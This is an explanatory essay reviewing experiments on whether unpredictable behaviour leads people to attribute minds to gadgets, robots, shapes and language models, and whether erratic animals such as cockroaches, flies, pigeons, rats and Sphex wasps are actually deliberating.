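| Gadgets rated in a brain scanner | 23 | 1–5 | Unpredictable: 2.73 | Predictable: 1.58 | d = 1.36 |
| Robot answering questions | 55 | 1–5 | Half yes, half no: 1.87 | Mostly yes: 1.57; mostly no: 1.26 | r = .34 |
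| Clips of a robot | 63 | 1–7 | Paid to predict: 2.20 | Not paid: 1.65 | d = 0.56 |

All four results were in the direction the theory predicts, but every average was below the midpoint of its scale. Unpredictability made people somewhat less sure that a gadget had no mind, without convincing many that it had one. The effect in the first experiment is also smaller than its reported effect size suggests, because the two averages differ by only about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings.

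One gadget in the first experiment was Clocky, a furry alarm clock that makes it hard to keep pressing snooze. In the predictable version, the owner can program it either to run away or to jump on top of them. In the unpredictable version, it does one or the other, and nobody chooses which. Participants rated how well they could control each gadget but not how well they could predict it, so the unpredictable gadgets may have received higher ratings for mind because they acted independently of their owners, rather than because they were hard to predict. An alarm clock that always ran away, and that nobody could reprogram, would separate the two explanations.

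Waytz and colleagues considered another explanation, that people think of humans as unpredictable and so think of humans when they read about an unpredictable gadget. They asked 39 other people whether predictable movement or movement that could go one of two ways at random was more typical of a human. Twenty-four (62 per cent) chose predictable movement. This counts against the explanation and suggests that people who see a mind in an erratic gadget aren't applying a general belief that minds are erratic.

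The brain-scanning experiment was meant to show whether people who said a gadget had a mind of its own were speaking figuratively. Only one area, centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, was more active for the unpredictable gadgets. This area is also active when people think about other people's minds, and its activity rose and fell with that of other areas involved in thinking about people. Waytz and colleagues concluded that the attributions may be more than a metaphor, but they acknowledge that the same area is involved in processing rewards and prediction errors. In addition, the participants were answering a question about minds throughout, and may have thought harder about it when the answer wasn't an obvious no.

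In the third experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers came in random order, regardless of the questions. Depending on the version, half the answers were yes, eight in ten were yes, or eight in ten were no. Someone who knew these proportions would face an error of 1 bit per answer in the first version and 0.72 bits in the other two. Although those two were equally hard to predict, visitors found the version that mostly answered "no" much more predictable, perhaps because "no" happened to be the right answer to more of their questions. They also credited that version with the least mind. Their attributions seem to have followed how predictable the robot looked to them rather than how predictable it was.

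The fourth experiment kept the robot's behaviour the same and varied whether participants were paid to predict it. They watched six clips of a robot called R1, each of which stopped early, for example before R1 put some dishes either in the drawers or on the counter. One group guessed the endings and earned a dollar for each correct guess, while the other only read the two possible endings. Everyone rated R1 before seeing what it did. The paid group attributed more mind to R1. Because R1 was the same for both groups, the difference can't be evidence about R1. It came from wanting to predict what R1 would do, which fits Turing's 1948 suggestion that judgements of intelligence depend partly on the observer's state of mind. But the paid group also gave R1 slightly higher ratings for traits such as usefulness and durability, and the statistical test didn't establish that payment affected the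 mental traits more than the others.

Unpredictable machines also tend to annoy people, which might partly explain why people attribute minds to them outside the laboratory. A computer that freezes is hard to predict, but it also disrupts its owner's plans. In experiments by Carey Morewedge, cited by Waytz and colleagues, people were more likely to see an intentional agent behind an event if it was bad, and also if it was unexpected. The payment experiment avoids this problem because R1 did nothing to anyone in the study.

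### What the observer gains

According to the theory, attributing a mind should also satisfy the wish to predict. Waytz and colleagues tested this with 42 people who watched clips of a puppy, the sociable robot Kismet, Clocky rolling across a floor and some animated geometric shapes. Each person thought about two of these as if they were humanlike and described the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had treated as humanlike, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

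The researchers measured how well people felt they could predict behaviour but didn't check any of their predictions. Dennett's argument depends on the predictions being accurate. A gambler who thinks that a die is "due a six" may feel that he understands it better than someone who calls it random, but he won't predict its rolls any better.

The two halves of the theory make surveys hard to interpret, because difficulty in predicting something may prompt people to see a mind in it, which may then make it seem easier to predict. The students who reported more computer malfunctions also saw more mind in their computers. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (Roberts, Handley and Polito, 2024) found the opposite relationship. In that study, 289 people in the United Kingdom estimated the possible ranges for coronavirus cases, coronavirus deaths and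 the length of the pandemic. People with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphise were less uncertain. Both results fit the theory, so a survey correlation in either direction does little to test it.

### Randomness that passes for free choice

*Mistaking Randomness for Free Will* (Ebert and Wegner, 2011) compared complete randomness with complete regularity, which none of the experiments described so far did. It tested people's own actions first and then the actions of animated shapes.

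In the first experiment, 214 students (after exclusions) pressed P or Q a hundred times, following prompts on a screen. The prompts alternated between P and Q for some students and were random for the others. The students with random prompts reported more free choice, at 3.81 on a five-point scale compared with 3.41 for those with alternating prompts. The effect did not depend on whether the students believed in free will. Ebert and Wegner concluded that randomness in one's own behaviour adds to the experience of choosing freely.

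Two of the scale's four questions were about choosing freely. The other two asked whether the student could have pressed a different key and whether the key pressed was the unavoidable product of earlier events. Half the students in each group saw an advance notice such as "I'll press P" before each prompt. Random prompts clearly raised the scores on the second pair of questions, whether or not students saw the notice. The scores for choosing freely were also higher with random prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant in either half. A student whose prompts alternated could correctly have answered that each one was the product of the one before, without feeling any less free.

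In the other two experiments, participants were to imagine small coloured triangles as aliens. Each triangle moved forward, turned left or right, or rested. One repeated the same series of nine actions seven times, and another performed the nine actions in a new random order each time. The nine actions were three moves forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests, which can be arranged in 7,560 orders. An observer who knew this would have an average error of about 1.4 bits per action for the random triangle, and none for the repeating one after its first nine actions.

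In the version with fixed terrain, participants learned that the aliens could travel only on flat ground, which appeared on the screen as a white area covering exactly the places that the triangle was going to visit. The averages, again on five-point scales, were:

| Rating | Open ground (271 people): repeating | Open ground: random | Fixed terrain (91 people): repeating | Fixed terrain: random |
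|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 2.76 | 3.36 | 2.67 | 3.26 |
| Thoughtful about its behaviour | 2.70 | 3.21 | 2.45 | 3.36 |
| Conscious | 3.14 | 3.33 | 2.95 | 3.47 |
| Intelligent | 2.56 | 2.71 | 2.41 | 2.87 |
| Purposeful | 3.01 | 2.81 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Responsible for harm | 2.82 | 3.24 | 3.00 | 3.03 |

Randomness reliably raised ratings for free choice and thoughtfulness. The differences for intelligence and purpose were not significant in either version, and those for consciousness and responsibility were significant in only one version each. People therefore seem to treat predictive difficulty mainly as a sign that a thing is choosing, and much less as a sign that it is intelligent or has a purpose.

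Ebert and Wegner designed the terrain to show that these judgements were mistaken, since it shaped both triangles' behaviour equally and neither was choosing. But the terrain limited only where a triangle could go, not when it turned, rested or retraced its path, so a participant could reasonably have thought that the random one was choosing between the routes open to it. Participants were wrong about the triangle because a computer was shuffling its moves, and they hadn't been told this.

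Ebert and Wegner wrote that their results show only that randomness can help make an action look free, not that it is necessary or sufficient. Behaviour that is complex but fully determined might look just as free, in the same way that a pseudo-random generator's output looks random. They also thought that a random action has to make sense in its context to look free. A diner who picks at random between two dishes she likes may seem to be choosing freely, but she won't if she picks at random between a dish and the tablecloth.

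### The patterns that look most voluntary

Because Ebert and Wegner compared only the two extremes, their results leave open whether something in between would have scored higher still. Neuringer, Jensen and Piff (2007), in *Stochastic Matching and the Voluntary Nature of Choice*, had tested this. Participants watched series of choices on a screen, supposedly made by different "actors", along with the rewards that the choices earned. They judged how closely each actor resembled a real person choosing voluntarily. In fact all the actors were algorithms, which followed a rule from research on how animals and people divide their choices between rewarded options. For two options, and leaving aside any general preference for one of them, it is

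choices of A ÷ choices of B = (rewards from A ÷ rewards from B)ˢ

The exponent s represents how sensitive the actor is to rewards. In this example, A has produced three times as many rewards as B. The values of s below are only examples, and the errors are for an observer who knows the proportions.

| Exponent | Share of choices that go to A | Error per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores rewards) | 50% | 1 bit |
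| 1 (matches rewards) | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 3 (strongly favours the better option) | 96% | 0.22 bits |

In all five experiments, participants judged an actor most voluntary when it divided its choices between the options in the same proportion as its rewards. They gave lower ratings to actors that spread their choices more evenly, which were harder to predict, and to actors that nearly always took the better option, which were easier to predict. The choices also had to be probabilistic. An actor that endlessly repeated A, A, A, B could match its rewards exactly, but anyone could predict it after a few rounds.

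Patterned variation therefore scored higher than pure randomness. This supports the commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* who thought that the appearance of agency requires a mixture of pattern and randomness. It also means that people don't apply the simplest form of the evidence claim, that being harder to predict always means having more mind. Beyond some point, actors who were harder to predict looked less voluntary, presumably because their choices no longer seemed related to what they were getting.

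Observers' preference for matching can also mislead them. Suppose that A pays off three times as often as B, regardless of earlier choices. Someone who had compared the two options carefully would choose A every time. Given these results, observers would probably judge those choices less voluntary than those of an algorithm that chose B a quarter of the time, even though only the person had deliberated.

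### Robots that move and respond

Experiments with physical robots have given less consistent results. Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, tested two opposing predictions. A robot that moves out of step with people should seem more humanlike if people see more mind in what they can't predict, whereas a robot that copies them should seem more humanlike if they see more mind in what resembles themselves.

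One experiment's analysis covered 53 people, who each made head movements with a robot in two sessions, once in step with it and once out of step. The robot led half of the participants and followed the other half. Afterwards, the participants filled in questionnaires about the robot's mental states and decided how much money to share with it. They also did a reaction-time task with the robot beside them, which gives an indirect measure of how far people treat a partner as similar to themselves. Moving in or out of step made no difference to the questionnaire answers, the amount shared or the measure of similarity. It affected only overall reaction times, which were longer after out-of-step sessions in the group that the robot led.

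Heijnen and colleagues concluded that either their design was poor or synchrony doesn't affect anthropomorphism. The two effects might also have cancelled out. The robot that moved out of step may not have been hard to predict in the relevant sense, since participants knew beforehand that it would avoid copying them.

In 2022, Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska got a clearer result using the same kind of reaction-time task as a nonverbal Turing test. Participants worked beside a humanoid robot called iCub. Sometimes a person in another room controlled its button presses, and sometimes a program whose response times varied about as much as a human's did. Participants recognised human control more often than chance but couldn't reliably tell when the program was in control.

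Unlike in the other experiments, the judges' answers here could be right or wrong, because some of the button presses came from a person. The experiment therefore had cases with a mind and cases without one, both of which are needed for a likelihood ratio. Human-like variation in timing can be evidence of a person if most machines respond with perfect regularity, but it loses its value once a programmer adds the same variation with a random number generator. Much of the variation in how fast people press buttons is presumably noise, so even when judges use it to identify a person correctly, they learn nothing from it about that person's beliefs or goals.

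Other research suggests that regular behaviour can lead people to see goals in a machine. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which an agent picks one of two objects and the objects then swap places. An agent that wanted the object it picked should follow it to its new position. Participants expected this of a human much more than of a robot, even a robot with a human form. They expected it more of the robot only after they had paid close attention while it made a series of goal-directed choices. On Dennett's view, a consistent preference should have this effect.

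Baker and colleagues studied cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that conflict with each other or with experience. In two experiments, people watched a short film of a robot whose behaviour might or might not have been intentional. Those who reported more dissonance attributed more mind to the robot. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people worked with a robot in a simulated chemical accident, and those who felt more dissonance saw less intention in computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the robot in the earlier study had disappointed its partners because its limits were obvious. If so, a surprise can raise or lower people's estimate of a machine, depending on whether the machine does better or worse than they expected.

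People also attribute minds to things that aren't behaving. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, showed 160 people still pictures of faces, ranging in small steps from a mechanical robot to a humanoid robot to a human. Ratings of mind barely changed between the two robots, then rose steeply as human features appeared. The pictures gave participants no behaviour to predict, so predictive difficulty is at most one cue among several.

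Even when people agree that a robot has a mind, they may disagree about what it thinks or feels. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, give the example of a robot that moves away when someone approaches. One person may think it is frightened and another that it is being polite. Phillips and de Visser distinguish the humanlike features that designers give a robot from the mental states that observers attribute to it, because the same features can lead to different attributions.

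### Judging language models

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to judge how conscious Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus seemed in 99 passages from its conversations. They examined eight features of the passages, including unexpectedness. Participants saw more consciousness in passages where the model reflected on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions, and less in passages that mainly displayed knowledge. The researchers did not single out unexpectedness as important.

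This is only one study of one model, but the result is plausible. People judging whether a triangle has a mind have nearly no evidence except the pattern of its movements. A chatbot's output also includes statements about feelings and thoughts, which bear much more directly on whether it has a mind, whether or not they are true. A passage about the model's feelings could influence readers even if they expected it, for example because they had just asked about those feelings.

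### People whose every decision is predicted

In *It's OK if "My Brain Made Me Do It"* (2014), Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter tested whether people still regard someone as free when they learn that a scientist can predict all her decisions. They should not if they think that minds or free will require unpredictability. Participants read about a future brain scanner that uses earlier brain activity to predict, with perfect accuracy, everything a person will decide and do. Most still thought that she acted of her own free will and was responsible for what she did. They were much less inclined to think so if the technology also let someone manipulate her decisions. The pattern was similar when mind readers made the predictions instead of a scanner.

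The participants in the scanner study were judging a human being, which may explain why this result differs from the experiments on triangles, in which predictable behaviour looked less free. It may also explain the difference from a finding by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe, cited by Ebert and Wegner, that most people consider free will incompatible with a fully deterministic universe when the question is put in abstract terms. The participants already had every reason to think that the person had beliefs and goals. In the terms of the evidence claim, the prior odds of a mind were so high that predictability could hardly change them, whereas people judging the triangle had little else to go on.

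The effect of manipulation suggests that participants cared whether the woman's decision came from her own reasons. It could still come from them if it was perfectly predicted, but it may not if a technician can alter it.

Research on blame supports the same conclusion. In *Not the free will worth looking for*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that changing people's general belief in free will did not affect how they judged a wrongdoer, but changing how capable of choice that particular wrongdoer seemed had a strong effect. Responsibility is part of what makes something a person, and neither study suggests that people deny it to someone merely because they can predict her actions.

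## Experiments on erratic behaviour in animals

Many animals probably have minds, unlike the gadgets and triangles that people judged in the laboratory, so an erratic animal can't refute the sufficiency claim the way a die can. But experiments on animals can show whether a creature has to deliberate to be hard to predict. Most of these experiments involve situations where being predictable is a disadvantage, such as escaping from a predator or playing against an opponent.

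### Escape

If a moth always dodged to the left, a bat could learn to turn left too. In 1970, the biologists D. A. Humphries and P. M. Driver used the term *protean behaviour*, after the shape-changing Greek god Proteus, for escape that varies so that a predator cannot anticipate it. Natural selection could favour such behaviour even if the prey did not know that anything was trying to predict it.

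*Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories* (Domenici, Booth and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on five cockroaches. The researchers startled each one 75 to 93 times with puffs of air, filmed its escapes, and measured the angle between the wind and its escape direction, with 180 degrees meaning directly away. The angles clustered around 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees, whereas earlier researchers had mostly attributed the wide spread of escapes to random noise. The clusters were clear in four of the five animals and blurred in the fifth, and they reappeared in 86 other cockroaches, each startled once.

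A predator that knew the four angles and thought them equally likely would still face 2 bits of uncertainty. If the cockroach was equally likely to choose any of 12 directions spaced 30 degrees apart, the uncertainty would rise to 3.6 bits, but some of those directions lead towards the predator.

The size of the turns varied smoothly rather than taking a few fixed values, and cockroaches that ran almost straight ahead tended to be facing along one of the preferred angles already. Nobody knew what determined which angle a cockroach took. Hairs at the rear of the cockroach detect the wind, and a fairly small number of nerve cells carry the signal to the centres that produce the turn. A mechanism in this pathway that picked one of four angles at random would explain the variation, without the cockroach comparing where each route might lead.

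It is less certain that the variation exists to confuse predators. Domenici and colleagues thought that the benefit came from having several escape angles, and that no particular angle was likely to matter. Kawabata, Akada and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*, derive preferred directions from the prey's turn and the point where the predator's attack ends, so particular angles may matter. In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022) had fish hunt robotic prey that fled either in the same direction every time or in random directions. The random prey gained no clear benefit, because the fish adjusted their behaviour. Unpredictability may help some desert rodents, however. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017) attribute these rodents' ability to evade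 predators to their unpredictable escapes.

### Flies with nothing to respond to

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) studied how fruit flies behave when nothing around them changes. They glued each of 13 flies to a small copper hook in the middle of a white, evenly lit drum. The fly could beat its wings and try to turn, but it stayed in place and its view never changed. A meter recorded the turning force for half an hour. Two other groups of 13 flies could rotate the drum, which was marked with a single stripe for one group and an even pattern for the other.

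All the flies made sudden attempts to turn, including those in the blank drum. If an insect only responds to stimuli, and the rest of its behaviour is noise, the intervals between these turns should look like the output of some random process. The researchers compared them with three:

| Random process | How the flies differed from it |
|---|---|
| Poisson: a turn is equally likely at every moment | The flies had too many long intervals |
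| Cox: the chance of a turn also varies at random | The process had similar long intervals, but the order of the flies' intervals mattered too, and shuffling them destroyed a pattern |
| Branched Poisson: each random process in a chain drives the next | Intervals far apart in time were more strongly related in the flies |

Maye and colleagues then fitted mathematical models to part of each record and used them to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which a small change can have a disproportionate effect, forecast better than linear ones. Forecasts of the intervals were poor and improved only slightly, but forecasts of the raw turning force were much better. They concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", an unstable and largely deterministic process that produces turns without any stimulus. A later reanalysis, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate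 cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, also found little randomness in flies that had nothing to respond to.

The tests rule out particular kinds of noise by finding order in the flies' behaviour. Anyone who sees the beginnings of a will in that behaviour is therefore relying on the part of it that turned out to be predictable.

Björn Brembs, one of the researchers, used such findings in a 2011 review to argue that spontaneity is a biological basis for free will. According to *Predictable or Not?*, which summarises the review, he argued that invertebrates are unpredictable enough to meet a precondition for free choice. One of his examples came from the biologist Seymour Benzer, who put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other. Most of the flies ran to the light. When Benzer separated the runners from the rest and tested both groups again, the same percentage ran in each,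 and he remarked that "an individual fly will make its own decision".

Benzer's result rules out two fixed types of fly, one that always runs and one that never does. But a box of identical loaded coins would give the same result. If each coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, about 70 per cent will land heads on the second toss, whether they landed heads or tails on the first. Flies are also less alike than these coins. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues, including Brembs, tested flies in a maze with a light arm and a dark arm (*Collective action or individual choice*, 2021) and found both lasting individual differences and spontaneous variation.

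The more elaborate structure in the tethered flies' turns has a similarly simple explanation, because a very small mechanism can produce variation that is neither regular nor random. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.300, the first three results are 0.84, 0.54 and 0.99. Starting from 0.301 changes each of these by less than 0.005, but after ten steps the two series have reached 0.04 and 0.62. A nonlinear model could forecast the next step almost perfectly and a linear one could not, even though the rule that generates the series is one line long and involves no goals or beliefs.

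Maye and colleagues inferred that the fly has only a few such processes, since combining many would have hidden the nonlinear pattern. They built a simulated fly from three connected units, one that triggered turns and two that produced left and right turns while suppressing each other. One setting produced turns that looked like a fly's and another produced the nonlinear pattern, but no setting produced both. The simulation therefore doesn't explain the flies' behaviour, though the researchers expected that fairly simple models could.

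The difference between noise and instability matters because reducing noise in the nerve cells would make a fly easier to predict if noise caused its erratic behaviour, but would have little effect if instability did. Evolution can also adjust an unstable circuit to suit the animal's way of life. This supports the view that the variation is the fly's own and may be useful to it, but doesn't show that the fly considers alternatives before it turns.

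### Rewarding variation

Animals can also learn to be unpredictable. Allen Neuringer and his colleagues argue that reward can increase or decrease the variability of behaviour, just as it can change the force or speed of a response. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, describe the main evidence, which Page and Neuringer published in 1985. Pigeons pecked a left and a right key in sequences of eight, and got food only if the latest sequence differed from a set number of previous ones. In one experiment this number rose in stages from 5 to 50. The pigeons' sequences became more varied until the number reached 25, then slightly less varied.

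Intermittent reward alone can make behaviour more variable, so researchers included a control condition in which pigeons received food on a similar schedule whatever they pecked. These pigeons repeated themselves much more.

There are 256 possible sequences of eight pecks on two keys. A pigeon that pecked at random would produce a sequence different from all of its previous 50 on about 82 per cent of trials, without remembering any of them. To succeed every time by following a plan, it would need to work through at least 51 different sequences in order and keep its place. When the requirement is this strict, pecking at random is therefore an easier way to earn food than following a plan.

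Other results suggest that memory interferes with varied behaviour. In an experiment by Morris, pigeons had to produce sequences of four pecks that differed from the previous two. They met this requirement in fewer than 32 per cent of their sequences when they could peck freely, but in about 75 per cent when the keys went dark for two seconds after each peck. Alcohol disrupts an animal's ability to repeat a trained sequence, but barely affects an animal that is already varying its responses. Neuringer took such findings as signs of an internal random process that does not depend on remembering earlier responses.

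Barry Schwartz had earlier failed to train pigeons to vary their pecking, and concluded that reward produces only repetition. His pigeons had to peck each of two keys exactly four times, and a fifth peck on either key ended the trial. Only 70 of the 256 possible sequences of eight pecks satisfy this rule, so a pigeon pecking at random would have failed 73 per cent of the time. Page and Neuringer blamed the rule for the pigeons' failure.

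Nergaard and Holth accept that these schedules make animals vary, but doubt that reward acts on variability itself. They think each sequence strengthens when it earns food and weakens when it no longer does, so the animal keeps switching sequences in a way that looks random. They point out that variability doesn't behave like other trained responses. Delaying the food weakens a trained repetition but leaves variability largely intact. As the food gets closer, animals trained to repeat become more accurate, whereas those trained to vary become less variable. The control condition doesn't rule out their explanation either, since a control pigeon could peck the same sequence indefinitely and still get food from time to time.

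This dispute is about how reward produces variability, and neither side's explanation requires the pigeon to represent possible sequences and compare their results. The experiments are therefore evidence that an animal can become very hard to predict without deliberating.

In *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action* (2010), Neuringer and Jensen propose that voluntary acts serve a purpose and become more or less variable when that would serve the purpose better. Neuringer has never treated randomness alone as a mark of will. The paper gives the example of submarine captains in the Second World War who rolled dice to decide which way to turn. A captain may have thought hard about whether to use dice, but he didn't think about the angle, so an enemy who recorded only the angles could learn nothing about his reasoning.

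### Rats against a computer

In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) found a way to tell when rats were using a strategy and when they were choosing at random. On each trial, a rat chose between a left and a right port while a computer tried to predict the choice from the rat's past behaviour. The rat was rewarded only if the computer guessed wrong. A rat choosing at random would win half the time against any opponent, so winning more often requires some grasp of how the opponent predicts.

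The rats played against three computer opponents. The first reacted only when a rat strongly favoured one side after a particular series of choices and rewards, while the second reacted to any such bias. The third used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak clues into a strong prediction. Against the first opponent, the rats won 42 per cent of trials. When the researchers replayed the same choices against the other two, they would have won 34 per cent against the second and 31 per cent against the third.

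Some rats eventually won up to 60 per cent of trials against the first opponent, so they must have been exploiting its weaknesses. Against stronger opponents, the rats' choices became less patterned. These rats won about as often in their first sessions as rats facing the first opponent. They could have done this by using a cleverer strategy or by giving up strategy altogether.

To test whether the rats were still paying attention to their results, Tervo and colleagues secretly changed the game. The sequence left-left-right now always earned a reward, and other choices earned one only occasionally. Random choices would win about 16 per cent of trials, and repeating the sequence would win 33 per cent. A rat that was still paying attention should discover that repeating the sequence won more often.

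| | After the second opponent | After the third opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rats tested | 8 | 16 |
| Trials won in the third session of the new game | 23.8% | 14.5% |
| Did they find the pattern? | Yes, as well as rats with long training | No, they did no better than chance |

At first, the rats that had faced the third opponent produced the winning sequence by accident about as often as the others, but they didn't learn from it. They might have been testing so many complicated patterns that they missed a simple one. The researchers checked this by simulating learners that tracked up to six previous steps. None of these learners did both as well as the rats against the third opponent and as badly in the new game, unless the researchers withheld feedback in that game.

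For a second line of evidence, Tervo and colleagues used a drug to temporarily silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that seems to help animals build models of their surroundings. Rats that had learned the left-left-right sequence no longer produced it more often than chance, though they still started each trial correctly and then went to one of the ports. Against the third opponent, silencing the region made no detectable difference, which suggests that the rats had already stopped using it to choose.

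Silencing the region made the rats harder to predict when they played against the second opponent. An observer who knew up to three of a rat's previous choices and their results would have had an error of about 0.93 bits per choice instead of 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. The rats also won more, 47.6 per cent of trials instead of 44.5, because their strategy had been producing patterns that the computer could exploit.

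Noradrenaline, a chemical that signals arousal in the brain, appears to control the switch. When the researchers increased its release in the anterior cingulate cortex, rats that had faced the second opponent failed to find the hidden pattern. When they reduced its release, rats that had faced the third opponent found the pattern after all, and won 22 per cent of trials in the third session. Most of these brain experiments used only three to eight rats, but increasing and reducing noradrenaline release had opposite effects, as expected if it controls the switch.

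Unpredictability would therefore have been a misleading sign of thought in this experiment. The choices that were hardest to predict came from rats that were ignoring what had happened before, and disabling a brain region involved in strategy made choices harder to predict. If "deliberation" means using a model of the opponent, the likelihood ratio for these choices was below 1. The ratio for having a mind in the broad sense was probably about 1, since a rat still wants the reward when it chooses at random.

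The results do not show that the strategic rats deliberated. A rat might exploit a weak opponent through learned habits, and testing for planning requires other experiments. The results also do not show that random choices never involve thought. Tervo and colleagues think that the rats first tried to work out the third opponent and became random only after repeated failure. They compare this to learned helplessness, the passivity that can develop when an animal's actions seem to make no difference.

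People appear to do something similar. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that human players of a competitive game tended to choose more randomly after losing, and that those who did this most were less successful. It also notes that random choice is a safe default against an opponent who can work out a player's strategy.

### Mind as an inhibition network

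Moriyama and colleagues (2020), in *Mind as a Behavioral Inhibition Network*, draw almost the opposite lesson from erratic animals. They propose that unpredictable acts give us the impression that an animal has a mind, and that "mind" in the everyday sense means the source of this unpredictability. They go on to suggest what the source is:

1. An animal has many behaviour-generating modules, each of which detects a stimulus and produces a response such as feeding, turning or curling up.
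2. While one module is active, others are ready to act, and something has to hold them back.
3. The active module inhibits the modules it is connected to, and these inhibit others in turn. Moriyama and colleagues call the modules that hold each other back the *behavioural inhibition network*, and identify it with the mind.
4. The connections in use change at random from moment to moment. This makes behaviour fluctuate, and occasionally a module that should have stayed quiet takes over, so that the animal does something unexpected.

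Their main evidence is earlier experiments in which animals faced problems that their species had probably never met. Pill bugs tend to alternate left and right turns when they meet obstacles, which normally takes them away from danger in a fairly straight line. Moriyama put them in a series of T-shaped mazes on turntables, where they could make 200 turns without getting anywhere. Some varied in how reliably they alternated, then climbed the walls and escaped. In another experiment, he tied pairs of pill bugs back to back with string. Some pairs managed to move when one bug climbed onto the other, or when one played dead and let the other drag it.

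Hermit crabs given only pairs of shells joined back to back either abandoned them or learned to share, with one crab stepping backwards as the other stepped forwards. Gobies, fish that normally shelter in the burrows of live shrimps, learned to retreat into an artificial burrow when a model shrimp emerged from it. Ants sometimes worked together to carry a sheet of food they liked less with grains of food they liked more on top.

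These experiments suggest that fairly simple animals can do new and useful things when their usual behaviour fails. None of them measured inhibition between modules or tested what happens when it is blocked, so they don't support the inhibition network over other explanations. Researchers have long known that animals' behaviour varies more when a response stops producing a reward, and a pill bug might start climbing for the same reason when turning fails.

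Moriyama and colleagues also point to power laws in the movements of the ants and the tied pill bugs, which they take as a sign that the fluctuations came from inside the animals. Under a power law, small changes are common and very large ones are rare, but less rare than under a bell curve. However, the Cox process in the fruit-fly study, which was only a random process with a varying rate, produced a power law much like the flies' own. Maye and colleagues warned that the mechanism can't be inferred from such a distribution.

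None of the animal experiments measured what people thought of the animals. The studies of human judges support a link between unpredictability and the impression of mind, but they do not support the claim that the source of the unpredictability is a mind.

The proposal becomes harder to accept when Moriyama and colleagues extend it to plants and stones. They note that an experienced stoneworker can get a flake of the intended shape by striking a flint in a particular place with a particular force. They compare this to a pill bug that turns right after turning left, and suggest that flint may contain similar modules. But a simple rule predicts the flint's behaviour well, so by their own definition that behaviour is no evidence of a mind. They were still looking for a way to put a stone in an unfamiliar situation and see whether it did anything unexpected.

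## Experiments that test animals for planning

The pigeons and rats in those experiments became hard to predict even though they did not plan their choices. By contrast, the digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of an animal that seems to plan until someone discovers the simple rule it follows.

The female wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it home as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside briefly as if to check the nest, then comes out and pulls it in. According to the story, if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. She is said to do this forty times in a row without ever pulling the cricket straight in. People who tell the story usually conclude that the routine never involved any thought, which is the necessity claim applied to a wasp.

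### How the wasp got its reputation

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the test in 1879. One of Fabre's wasps went back inside forty times, and the others he tested in her colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony of the same species some distance away, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in after two or three repetitions, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions, which suited his view that God had created each species with its instincts fixed.

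In the United States, George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test and found that their wasp changed her routine after a few trials. *The Science of Life*, a popular book of 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, reported both results in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who apparently took the story from that book, did not mention the Peckhams or name Fabre when he retold it in 1963. Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that merely looks intelligent. Dennett used the story for about thirty years, partly to express the fear that human beings might be sphexish too.

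Meanwhile, biologists went on testing wasps:

| Experimenter | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of *Sphex* | Up to 40 repeats in some colonies, only a few in another |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One *Sphex*, on three days | Dragged the prey in after a few repeats each time, seven at most |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei*, which hunts caterpillars | Up to 20 repeats, then dragged the prey in |
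| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the routine, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Some of these wasps therefore do repeat the visit endlessly, and this may not be stupid. Walter Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Jane Brockmann thought going in again was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the nest.

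The wasps that broke the routine are also weak evidence of thought, because an animal may simply become less likely to repeat an action that keeps failing. One of Teschner's wasps did something more impressive, though this is only a single case. Her caterpillar slid down a steep slope six times while she was turning round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and used her legs to stop it sliding while she turned.

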